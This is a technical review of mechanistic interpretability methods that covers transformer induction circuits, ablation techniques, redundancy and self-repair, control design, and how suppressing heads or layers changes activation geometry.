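# Testing Circuit Hypotheses by Predicting How Activation Geometry Changes When Layers Are Suppressed

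## The induction circuit and the test in outline

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computation a neural network performs by examining its weights and internal activity. Much of their work involves circuit hypotheses, which are claims that specified components of the network, connected in a specified way, carry out a specified computation. They usually test such a hypothesis by suppressing a component, which means removing or weakening its output while the network runs, and checking whether performance on some task falls.

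A newer kind of check, which has no settled name, also uses the network's activations. An activation is a vector, a list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. Activation geometry is the way a set of these vectors is arranged, including which ones lie close together, whether they form clusters, and how many dimensions they fill. If a circuit hypothesis is correct, suppressing the circuit should change the geometry in a particular way, and a researcher can predict that change and then measure whether it happens. The main example is the induction circuit, which a language model uses to continue a pattern that has already occurred in its text.

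### Residual stream, heads and layers

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It converts each token into a vector called an embedding, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the resulting vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

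*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that makes circuit hypotheses easier to state. Its central object is the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128. Components can therefore easily write to separate subspaces without interfering with one another's output.

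A layer normally contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately, and several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from earlier positions to later ones. Leaving aside some scaling details, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $a_{i,j}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$. The attention weights for each $i$ are positive and add up to one. They come from

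$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\right).$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ is the key, and attention is high where the two match. The query-key (QK) half of a head determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) half, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from there. One can study either half while holding the other fixed.

Layer order matters because a head reads only the embeddings and what earlier layers have written. A first-layer head reads only the embeddings, while a second-layer head also reads the first layer's output. An earlier head can therefore change a later head's queries, its keys, or the content it copies. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. In its basic form, the induction circuit uses K-composition.

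### How the circuit continues a pattern

In a text of the form "A B ... A", a good guess for the next token is B. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an early layer attends one place back, to A, and writes information about A into the residual stream. The vector at that position then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

When A occurs again, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from it and compares that query with the keys at all earlier positions. The head's key weights read from the subspace that holds the tags, so the best match is the position of B, whose tag is "preceded by A", rather than the earlier A. The head attends to B, and its OV circuit copies B into the residual stream at the current position, which raises the logit of B. If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token and has almost no effect.

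The match depends on the tag at B, and the identity of B matters only for the copying, so the circuit works even on strings of random tokens, where knowledge of language would not help. The circuit needs two attention layers because the key at B has to depend on the token before B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this requirement by changing the architecture so that each key was a blend of the key at its own position and the key one position back. With this change, one-layer models showed a jump in learning from context that ordinary one-layer models never show.

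Olsson and colleagues report evidence of another mechanism for the same behaviour in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first head attends from the second A to the earlier A and copies its position number, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Both mechanisms lead the model to predict B, but only the one described earlier puts a "preceded by A" tag on the vector at B. The two hypotheses therefore predict different activations even when they predict the same output.

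### Two scores for finding the heads

To find the heads, researchers usually feed the model a sequence of $N$ random tokens followed by an exact repeat, $2N$ tokens in all. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the induction score of a head as

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\,t+1}.$$

The token at position $N+t$, in the second copy, first occurred at position $t$, so $t+1$ is the position of the token that followed it. If one draws the attention weights as a square grid, the score is the average along a single diagonal. The previous-token score is the average along the diagonal just below the main one:

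$$P = \frac{1}{2N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{2N} a_{i,\,i-1}.$$

A score of 1 would mean that the head spends all its attention on the expected token.

Scoring procedures vary. Bajaj and colleagues set $N$ to 1,000, while Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and computed the previous-token score on ordinary training text. Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance. In the models of seven to nine billion parameters that Bajaj and colleagues examined, the average induction score ranged from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in the base version of Mistral-7B. These averages are surprisingly high for a trait of a few specialised heads, and they leave no obvious cutoff.

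Both scores also measure only the QK half of the head. Olsson and colleagues therefore require a second property, copying, which means the head's output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a small number of heads attended exactly where an induction head should but failed this requirement because they lowered the attended token's logit.

### From two-layer models to large ones

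Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in transformers small enough to analyse from their weights, with two attention layers and no MLPs. In one such model, several second-layer heads used the output of a first-layer head that mostly attended to the previous token. When they ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, the second-layer heads attended to the positions expected of induction heads.

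A further check used the model's weights. If the account is right, the QK half, combined with the previous-token head, should favour pairs of identical tokens, and the OV half should raise the logit of whatever token it receives. Both properties tend to give a matrix positive eigenvalues, and all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both halves. The team later found a bug in the code behind its composition diagram. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even in this toy model, then, the circuit had more parts than the simple account describes.

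Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning in transformers of any size. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token. They followed 34 models through training. In a narrow window early in training, from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, and induction heads formed during the same period.

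"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports causal evidence for small models. The researchers zeroed heads one at a time and found that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. They held the attention patterns of later heads fixed, which preserves a previous-token head's contribution to the circuit even when that head is zeroed. The result is therefore much more informative about induction heads than about previous-token heads. They had no complete set of ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. Their table rates the evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning as strong and causal in small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational in large ones. They also suggest that training may teach the model to combine layers in general at that moment, and that induction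 heads may be only one of several results.

The larger claim has not held up well for in-context learning in the more common sense of picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples illustrate, in 12 models of up to seven billion parameters. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy. But when they spared the heads that also ranked high as function vector heads, accuracy in models above one billion parameters fell about as much as it would from removing random heads. Induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters when measured by the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues used, though the gap shrank as models got larger.

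The narrower claim that induction heads continue literal repeats has held up better. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 shuffled words and then repeated one of them. Most of the models they tested gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it the first time. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, that probability fell from 0.00417 with one induction head removed to 0.00018 with a hundred removed. Removing a hundred random heads instead raised the probability in all but one model. Llama-3.1-8B hardly favoured the following word even with its heads intact, so removing induction heads could lower the probability only slightly.

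### Fuzzy matching in a production model

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied induction in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Induction heads in the early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers worked more loosely, which the team calls fuzzy induction. In one text, a line ends in "dream" and a later line ends in "gleam". Although "gleam" had not appeared before, one head attended from it to the line break after "dream".

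To see why, the team split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to a recognisable property. The largest contribution came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, paired with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On the OV side, the head copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so only the matching was fuzzy. Other heads matched words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

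*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) starts from a related puzzle. Token-by-token copying should struggle with translation, because a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. The paper proposes that two sets of heads work in parallel, with token induction heads copying verbatim and concept induction heads handling translation and other fuzzy copying.

The standard score misses much of this. Luger and colleagues computed theirs on ordinary text instead of random strings but still counted only exact token matches, so it did not track fuzzy induction. They also found that an early-layer head, known from previous work for measuring line width, linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Suppressing such a head to target one behaviour also suppresses the others.

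### The test in five steps

If suppressing a model's previous-token heads stops it from continuing repeated strings, suppressing its induction heads should have much the same effect, because an induction head cannot find B without the tag. The drop in accuracy shows that both kinds of head matter, but not which kind writes the tag and which copies. Yin and Steinhardt's few-shot result points to a similar problem, in which earlier researchers saw a real drop in accuracy and attributed to induction heads work that other heads were probably doing.

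The activations should differ between the two cases. Without previous-token heads, the vectors at positions that follow the same token lose a component they had in common. Without induction heads, that component stays, and what disappears is the copied B at the second A. A test that makes use of this has five steps:

1. Name the circuit: which heads or layers belong to it, what each one reads and what it writes.
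2. Derive a geometric signature, meaning a specific change in a stated geometric measure, at stated layers, that should follow if the circuit stops working.
3. Suppress the named heads or layers, for instance by setting their output to zero or to its average.
4. Measure the geometry with and without the suppression.
5. Compare the result with what rival explanations would lead one to expect.

The result counts as a prediction only if the second step comes before the fourth, and published studies do not always follow that order. They also differ in what they suppress. Removing a layer's whole output removes every head in it, including those outside the circuit.

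Behavioural scores can miss part of the induction circuit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped a model's heads into communities using only the weights, then froze one community's output at its average, which removed virtually all of the model's induction ability. The five heads in that community that a behavioural score had picked out accounted for only 60.8% of this ability. The other members had almost no effect individually, but suppressing only those five would have left a good part of the circuit running. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) first finds candidate heads with a spectral measure of each head's output that needs no labels, then screens them by where they attend on the task.

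For the last step, the simplest rival explanation is that removing any comparable set of heads would have changed the geometry just as much. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* addressed the corresponding concern about behaviour by using five random sets of heads as controls, each with the same number of heads per layer as the community it froze. A geometric test needs controls matched at least as closely, because suppressing almost any head changes the activations.

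## Suppressing heads and layers, and what else the suppression does

A head adds a vector to the residual stream at each token position. To suppress the head, a researcher replaces that vector with another, which may be all zeros, and the replacement becomes part of the measured geometry. Researchers who suppress the same head with different replacements can therefore see different changes, some of which have nothing to do with the circuit.

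### Four replacements for a head's output

Let $h_i$ be the output of a head at position $i$ of a text $s$, and $\tilde h_i$ the vector that replaces it. The common choices are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero ablation:}\quad & \tilde h_i = 0 \\
\text{mean ablation:}\quad & \tilde h_i = \bar h = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t^{(n)} \\
\text{resample ablation:}\quad & \tilde h_i = h_i(s') \\
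\text{optimal ablation:}\quad & \tilde h_i = a^{*}, \quad a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[L(s;\, h \leftarrow a)\right].
\end{aligned}
$$

The mean runs over $N$ reference texts of $T$ tokens each, $s'$ is a second text, and $L$ is the model's loss when the head writes the same vector $a$ at every position.

Zero ablation is the simplest method to run, but Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that zero is an arbitrary value for a component. The output of many heads includes a constant vector that doesn't depend on the input, and zeroing the head removes that constant along with the information. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies with the input.

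Researchers also compute the mean in different ways. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* averages over both texts and positions, so a suppressed head can no longer pass on any information about position. Li and Subramani average separately at each token position, which preserves the part of the head's output that depends only on position. In a geometric test, averaging at each position can leave differences between positions that averaging over all positions removes.

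Zero ablation and mean ablation with a single overall mean produce exactly the same distances between activations just after the head writes to the residual stream. If $x_i$ is the residual vector at that point and $h_i$ is the head's output, zero ablation gives $x_i - h_i$ and mean ablation gives $x_i - h_i + \bar h$. The extra $\bar h$ is the same at every position, so it cancels in the difference between any two vectors. The two methods differ in the lengths of the vectors, in their angles measured from the origin, and in what later layers compute from them.

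Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output it produces on a second text. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it because the component then only takes values that it would actually produce. The choice of second text largely determines what the experiment tests. In one *MIB* task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". If the second text replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it produces the right name.

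In the induction circuit, replacing a previous-token head's output with its output on an unrelated text puts the wrong tag at each position. Vectors that follow the same token then lose their shared component, as they do under mean ablation, but they also scatter because each receives a different wrong tag. A researcher who predicts a change in the spread of these vectors therefore has to say whether the prediction assumes mean ablation or replacement from another text.

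Optimal ablation replaces an activation with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. Mueller and colleagues approximated it by fitting the constants on each task's data, and compared circuits found with different ablation methods. They scored each method by how far its circuits' behaviour was from the full model's across a range of circuit sizes, with 0 the best score. On the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, one fast search method scored 0.03 with resample ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal ablation, while random circuits scored 0.75. But the scoring also used resample ablation, so, as they acknowledge, one would expect resample ablation to do well.

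The order was different when the team tested the methods on a model they had trained to contain a particular circuit. They scored how well each method ranked the circuit's true connections above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and resample ablation 0.73. These differences are small and give little reason to treat any one of the three as the correct method.

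### Blocking a pattern, scaling and skipping

A researcher can also leave most of the head alone and change only where it attends:

$$\tilde h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde a_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

For example, setting the second A's attention score for B to minus infinity before the softmax blocks the induction match. B then gets zero weight, and the softmax divides the weight it would have had among the other positions. The head still copies, but from the wrong positions, so its output changes direction more than it shrinks.

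Bajaj and colleagues also intervened on attention scores, setting those of a suppressed head to minus infinity for zero ablation and to their mean for mean ablation. If all scores for a position are equal, the softmax spreads attention evenly and the head writes an average of what it would copy from all earlier positions in that text. This average depends on the text, unlike the fixed average in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, although both studies call their method "mean ablation".

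The reverse intervention, which Olsson and colleagues used, holds attention patterns fixed while removing another head's output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) includes code for it. The code runs the model once and stores its attention patterns. It then runs the model again, inserts the stored patterns in the heads that are to keep them, and sets the output of the suppressed heads to zero.

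One experiment used a variant of suppression to measure what the first-layer heads contribute in a small two-layer model. With the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors fixed at their normal values, zeroing the first layer's output lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. By the end of training, then, the first-layer heads mattered almost entirely through their effect on those patterns and values. The same procedure would be useful in a geometric test because it separates the change caused directly by removing a previous-token head from the change caused by induction heads losing their match.

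Suppression can also be partial. If $f_\ell(x^\ell)$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, one can scale it by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + \alpha\, f_\ell(x^{\ell}).$$

The model runs normally at $\alpha = 1$ and skips the layer at $\alpha = 0$. For a single head, one can move the output towards zero, as $\alpha h_i$, or towards its average, as $\bar h + \alpha (h_i - \bar h)$. Just after the suppressed layer or head, the residual vectors move along a straight line as $\alpha$ falls. Later layers are not linear, so their activations can change slowly at first and then abruptly.

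A more drastic option removes directions instead of components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* selects two directions, stacks them as the columns of a matrix $V$, and replaces each residual vector $x$ with $x - VV^\top x$ at the input of every layer and before the final readout. In GPT-2 small, this removed 92.3% of the model's ability to copy from a repeated block, while removing two random directions removed 0.2%. The method is a poor fit for a geometric test because it flattens the activations along the chosen directions by construction, and its effect can't be attributed to a particular head. In Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model, it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 9.7 nats, so the model had lost much more than induction.

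### What a skipped layer takes with it

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The five heads with the highest induction scores are in layers 5, 6 and 7, counting from zero. Skipping those layers to remove the five heads would also remove 31 other heads and three MLPs. If the geometry then changed as predicted, the change could be due to the loss of the induction heads, the other heads or the MLPs.

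When a layer is suppressed, its MLP causes more of the side effects than its attention heads do. Li and Subramani searched for the components behind six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and logic, in five models of up to four billion parameters. In one of these models, Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were whole MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the beginning of the text. With one of their two search methods, removing the components found for a task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the components found for another task. They suggest that MLPs may do general work that every later computation depends on, such as storing knowledge or mapping tokens into a useful space. If so, skipping a layer removes some of that work too.

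The MLPs are not entirely separate from induction either. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranked GPT-2 small's neurons, the individual units of its MLPs, by how closely their output directions line up with what the five induction heads read. Removing the top 100 neurons destroyed less than 1% of the copying ability. Removing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, destroyed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. Many of the strongest neurons were in layer 4, which also holds the main previous-token head. Skipping layer 4 would therefore remove both that head and part of the MLPs' diffuse support for induction, and it would be hard to separate the two effects with a geometric measure.

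Suppressing only a layer's attention heads has different effects in different architectures. In GPT-2, the MLP reads the residual stream after the heads of the same layer have written to it, so suppressing the heads changes the MLP's input. In the Pythia models, the heads and the MLP read the same input in parallel, so suppressing the heads affects only later layers.

Skipping a single layer can also remove too little. Bajaj and colleagues suppressed induction heads in only the upper half or only the lower half of each model. Both had a weaker effect than suppressing the same number of induction heads across all layers. A circuit can thus span many layers while occupying a small part of each, so suppressing individual heads is a better way to test the induction circuit. Suppressing a whole layer is suited to testing hypotheses about what that layer does as a whole.

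### Side effects that alter the geometry

Suppressing a head would change some of the geometry even if the head had no part in the circuit. The most direct change is in the length of the residual vector. Removing a head's output takes one term out of the sum that makes up this vector, which usually shortens it but can lengthen it if the output pointed against the rest of the sum. Skipping a layer removes many terms and tends to change the length more. Some geometric measures change even when only the length does.

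Normalisation spreads the change further. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector, in many recent models by

$$\mathrm{norm}(x)_k = \frac{\gamma_k\, x_k}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} x_m^2}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\gamma_k$ is a learned weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The denominator depends on the whole vector. Suppose that a head writes a vector at right angles to the rest of the residual stream and half as long. The full vector is then $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$ times as long as the rest on its own. After zero ablation, everything that the other components wrote reaches the next reader about 12% larger than before. None of those components has changed, yet their share of the input has grown. If the head writes strongly at some positions and weakly at others, the increase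 also differs from position to position, which can shift clusters relative to one another.

Mean ablation reduces this problem because it keeps the average output. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* describes that average as a constant bias that later normalisation steps and readers are calibrated to, and argues that zeroing the average makes a head look more important than it is.

A more general concern is that suppression gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so their response may reveal little about how the model normally works. This criticism applies most strongly to zero ablation, but it also applies to the other methods. Mean ablation can replace a head's output with an average that the head never produces. Resample ablation uses a real output, but the model may never produce it in combination with the other heads' outputs, because it comes from a different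 text.

In GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, 43% of the variance in the residual stream lies along a single dimension. Deleting two random directions destroyed between 60% and 98% of this model's copying ability, though it has almost no effect in the GPT-2 models. So almost any suppression in GPT-Neo-125M would appear to confirm almost any hypothesis about induction.

### When zero and mean ablation disagree

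Zero ablation and mean ablation can point to different heads as the source of a feature. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, one feature becomes active when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. Zeroing head 3 in that layer lowers the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other head that was tried, so head 3 looks like the source. But mean ablation of head 3 raises the activation by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation comes from head 2, which raises the activation by 14% but had almost no effect when zeroed. A second feature, which responds to repeated phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods when head 6 was suppressed. These figures come from one informal run on a single layer, so their exact sizes mean little, but the first feature still shows that the two methods can disagree.

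Li and Subramani found much closer agreement on a larger scale. They repeated their main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and compared the drops in accuracy. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 at their main setting and between 0.90 and 0.97 at the others. On average, removing a task's circuit reduced accuracy more than removing random components did. As a fraction of the model's original accuracy, the average difference was 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation for one search method, and 0.11 and 0.14 for the other.

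The agreement was weaker for finer units. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlations at the same setting were 0.86 with one search method and 0.80 with the other. In the two Llama models, one method's neuron circuits looked clearly less important under mean ablation. The extra damage fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

The two results are compatible. Li and Subramani removed groups of components and measured accuracy, which depends only on whether the right answer still ranks first. The Gemma comparison removed one head and measured one direction in the activations. A geometric test also examines activations, often at a few heads, so it is closer to the Gemma comparison. High agreement on accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the geometry would agree as well.

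### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppression can also have too small an effect, which hides a circuit that exists. Several components may already do the same work, so that the rest are enough when one is suppressed (redundancy). Or a later component may change its output in response to the loss, within the same forward pass (self-repair). Both leave the model's answers intact, but they affect the geometry differently.

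Singh and colleagues studied redundancy in a two-layer model without MLPs. Each input sequence contained two labeled handwritten characters, then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two. The model had to give the third character's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could only succeed by finding the matching character and copying its label, as an induction head does. All eight heads in the second layer learned to do this to some extent.

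Removing any one second-layer head made almost no difference to accuracy, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered it to about 98%. The researchers then removed all but one second-layer head. With only the strongest left, accuracy was again about 98%. The seven weaker heads together could do what the strongest did alone, and their contributions appeared to add up. Removing heads only one at a time might have led the researchers to conclude that most of them did nothing.

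The first layer was also redundant. It had three previous-token heads, and any one of them was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform better than chance. The researchers did not use dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by randomly disabling units during training, so training did not force the model to develop these backups. When they trained the model with only one active head in the second layer, each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly. They suggest that the extra heads help the model learn faster, and they compare this redundancy with what earlier researchers found across whole layers of language models.

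Geometry can be more sensitive than accuracy when heads are redundant. If eight heads write the same label into the residual stream and seven are enough for the model to output it, suppressing one leaves the answer unchanged but still shrinks the part of the activation that encodes the label. A measurement just after the suppressed head should detect this. Self-repair makes the change harder to detect, because a later layer may write the missing information back. The predicted change would then appear in the layers right after the suppression and fade in later ones, so a test that measures only the last layer could reject a correct hypothesis.

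### Thirty heads in GPT-2 small

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* found the same kind of redundancy in trained language models. It measured copying with a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21 nats, a gain of 12.40. The study froze a community of thirty heads, including the five known induction heads.

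Mean-ablating the set removed 94.7% of the induction gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for layer-matched random sets. The loss on the first block fell only slightly, from 12.61 to 12.41, while the loss on the second rose to 11.76. Nearly all of the gain disappeared because the model largely stopped copying. The loss on ordinary text rose by only about half a nat.

Removing the community's five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the gain. Removing the previous-token head whose output aligns best with what all five read destroyed only 1.9%, and removing the remaining 24 heads destroyed 13.5%. But removing that previous-token head and those 24 together destroyed 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of their separate effects. This matters for any test that begins with the tag, because the standard account makes the previous-token head essential, yet removing the best candidate hardly affected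 copying. Other heads can probably supply the same information, so a researcher who suppressed only that one head might not see the predicted geometric change even though the circuit was real.

The study repeated the experiment in five more models. The table gives the share of the induction gain that each suppression destroyed. Both kinds of random set have as many heads as the community, and their values are medians over five draws. The figures for GPT-2 small come from new draws, so they differ slightly from the 1.9% above.

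| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads, matched by number only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
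| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the five best induction heads had almost no effect. The study attributes this to strong compensation by other heads, or self-repair. But it removed five heads from every model, regardless of how many the model had, so part of the reason may be that larger models have more induction heads and some were left in place. The experiment cannot distinguish this from self-repair.

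GPT-2 medium has the cleanest result after GPT-2 small, with a small community and control effects near zero. The results for the other models need more caution. In GPT-2 large, the community is about a quarter of all heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so much of the effect is general damage. A value above 100% means that the second block became harder to predict than the first. In Pythia-2.8B, the community holds more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which left too few other heads for layer-matched controls. Those controls shared 222 heads with the community, so very little can be concluded from their 90.5%. In GPT-Neo, even suppressing control heads from outside the community removed most of the gain, and the study rightly does not count that model as evidence.

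### Controls for a geometric test

Random controls for a geometric test should match the circuit layer by layer, because an early change passes through more of the network than a late one. Li and Subramani matched their random sets by number and type of component, so a set with three MLPs was compared with another set with three MLPs. This is enough to show that a circuit matters for accuracy, but not whether a difference in geometry comes from the circuit itself or from the layers it occupies. Matching the average norm of the heads' outputs would also help, since some heads add larger vectors to the residual stream than others.

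The control heads also have to come from outside the circuit, which is hard to ensure when some of the circuit's members are unknown. Bajaj and colleagues drew their control heads only from those ranked below the top 300 by induction score. This excludes obvious induction heads, but a low-scoring head could still be a previous-token head or one of the nearly inert heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found to matter in combination.

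One random set is not enough for a comparison. When the latter study removed the 24 remaining members of the community in GPT-2 small, the five matched random controls had a median effect of 5.6%, but one had an effect of 36.1%, perhaps because it included induction heads. If that had been the only control, the 24 heads would have looked less important than a random set. Even five controls give only a coarse comparison, because a circuit no different from a random set would have the largest effect of the six one time in six. With 19 controls, that chance falls to one in twenty.

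Comparing against random heads also doesn't test whether the change is specific to induction heads. Li and Subramani removed the components of one task and measured another, and that comparison is easy to adapt here. A researcher could suppress the same number of heads in the same layers, choosing heads behind an unrelated behaviour, and check whether the predicted signature also appears. If it does, the signature reflects the loss of any important heads and is only weak evidence about induction.

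The test should use at least two kinds of suppression, and mean and resample ablation are a sensible pair. A signature that appears only under zero ablation may come from shorter vectors and altered normalisation. One that appears under both mean and resample ablation is harder to dismiss, provided the researcher has worked out beforehand where the two should differ, as with the scatter that wrong tags add. Singh and colleagues' results also favour running the experiment in reverse, by suppressing all the other heads in the supposed circuit's layers and checking whether the geometry survives.

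Graded suppression helps with the remaining doubt about unfamiliar inputs. Scaling a head's output to 0.9 times its normal size keeps the activations close to those that later layers normally receive. If the predicted change has already begun, an abnormal reaction in those layers is a less likely cause. Researchers can also remove heads in order of their score, as Bajaj and colleagues did in steps from one head to 300. The effect did not change smoothly. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9b, the probability of the word that had followed the repeated one fell from 0.00354 with one head removed to 0.00068 with forty, then rose to 0.00159 with eighty. If they had tested only one of those points, they would have misjudged the size of the effect by a factor of two or more.

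## Measuring the arrangement of activations

Comparing a model with suppressed layers to the intact model means comparing thousands of activation vectors, each with thousands of coordinates. A geometric measure reduces these vectors to a few numbers and discards the other information in them. Some measures also change even when the arrangement of the vectors stays the same.

### Class means, single positions and paths

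Every measure needs a set of points, and a researcher can take several different sets from the same activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks over a grid of unrelated words, so that each word in the text was a grid neighbour of the word before it. For each word $c$ they computed a class mean, the average activation over the set $T_c$ of positions where the word occurred in the last 50 tokens:

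$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t \in T_c} x_t .$$

A grid of four by four words then gives 16 points. Averaging removes noise, but it also hides the influence of the preceding token. Suppose that the vector at each position is the sum of a part $e$ for the current word and a part $m$ for the word before it, as a previous-token head would produce. The class mean is then

$$\mu_c = e_c + \sum_{p} f(p \mid c)\, m_p ,$$

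where $f(p \mid c)$ is the share of occurrences of $c$ that follow $p$. The mean contains a blend of all the preceding words, and nobody can tell from it which one came before at any given position.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* plots both single positions and class means for the last 200 positions of a 1,400-token walk. Among the single positions, the occurrences of "math" after "plane" form a cluster between the averages for "plane" and "math", and those after "egg" form another between the averages for "egg" and "math". The class mean combines all occurrences of "math" into one dot. If the researcher instead groups positions by the preceding word, the average keeps $m$ and blends the different values of $e$. The researcher should therefore choose the grouping based on what a head writes under the hypothesis.

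Class means are also noisy because each one averages only a few activations. A random walk visits the four inner words of the grid twice as often as the corner words, so a 50-token window contains about four occurrences of each inner word and two of each corner word. jackransome's blog post *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* repeats the experiment but averages the last four occurrences of every word, which makes the noise more even.

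In classification tasks, each prompt usually gives one point in activation space. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared two choices for that point: the average activation over the tokens of the sentence to be classified, and the activation at the prompt's last token. An instruction naming the task and its categories had little effect on the sentence averages but made the categories clearly easier to separate at the last token. Measuring only the sentence averages would therefore have understated the instruction's effect. Worked examples in the prompt changed both the sentence averages and the last-token activations.

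A third option keeps the token order and treats one sequence as a path $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ through activation space. Only this option can show how the activations move from one token to the next.

### Principal components and plots

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which points vary most. With $\bar x$ as the average of $n$ points, the method computes the covariance matrix

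$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)^\top$$

and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which are the variances along successive perpendicular directions. Component $k$ carries a share $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ of the total. Researchers often plot the points on the first two components and look for the expected shape.

PCA ignores labels and ranks directions only by variance, so a plot of the first two components may miss the pattern of interest. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a ring that did not follow their usual order. The first two components still showed the usual weekly ring, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Someone who plotted only the first two would have seen no sign that the model had represented the new order.

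When jackransome kept the same words but changed their places on the grid, the planes that PCA found were barely aligned with one another. Suppressing a layer might likewise move a pattern into a different plane. The pattern would then seem to vanish if plotted in the original plane, and plotting it in a newly fitted plane would hide the move. Plotting software also usually stretches the axes to fill the figure, which hides any shrinkage.

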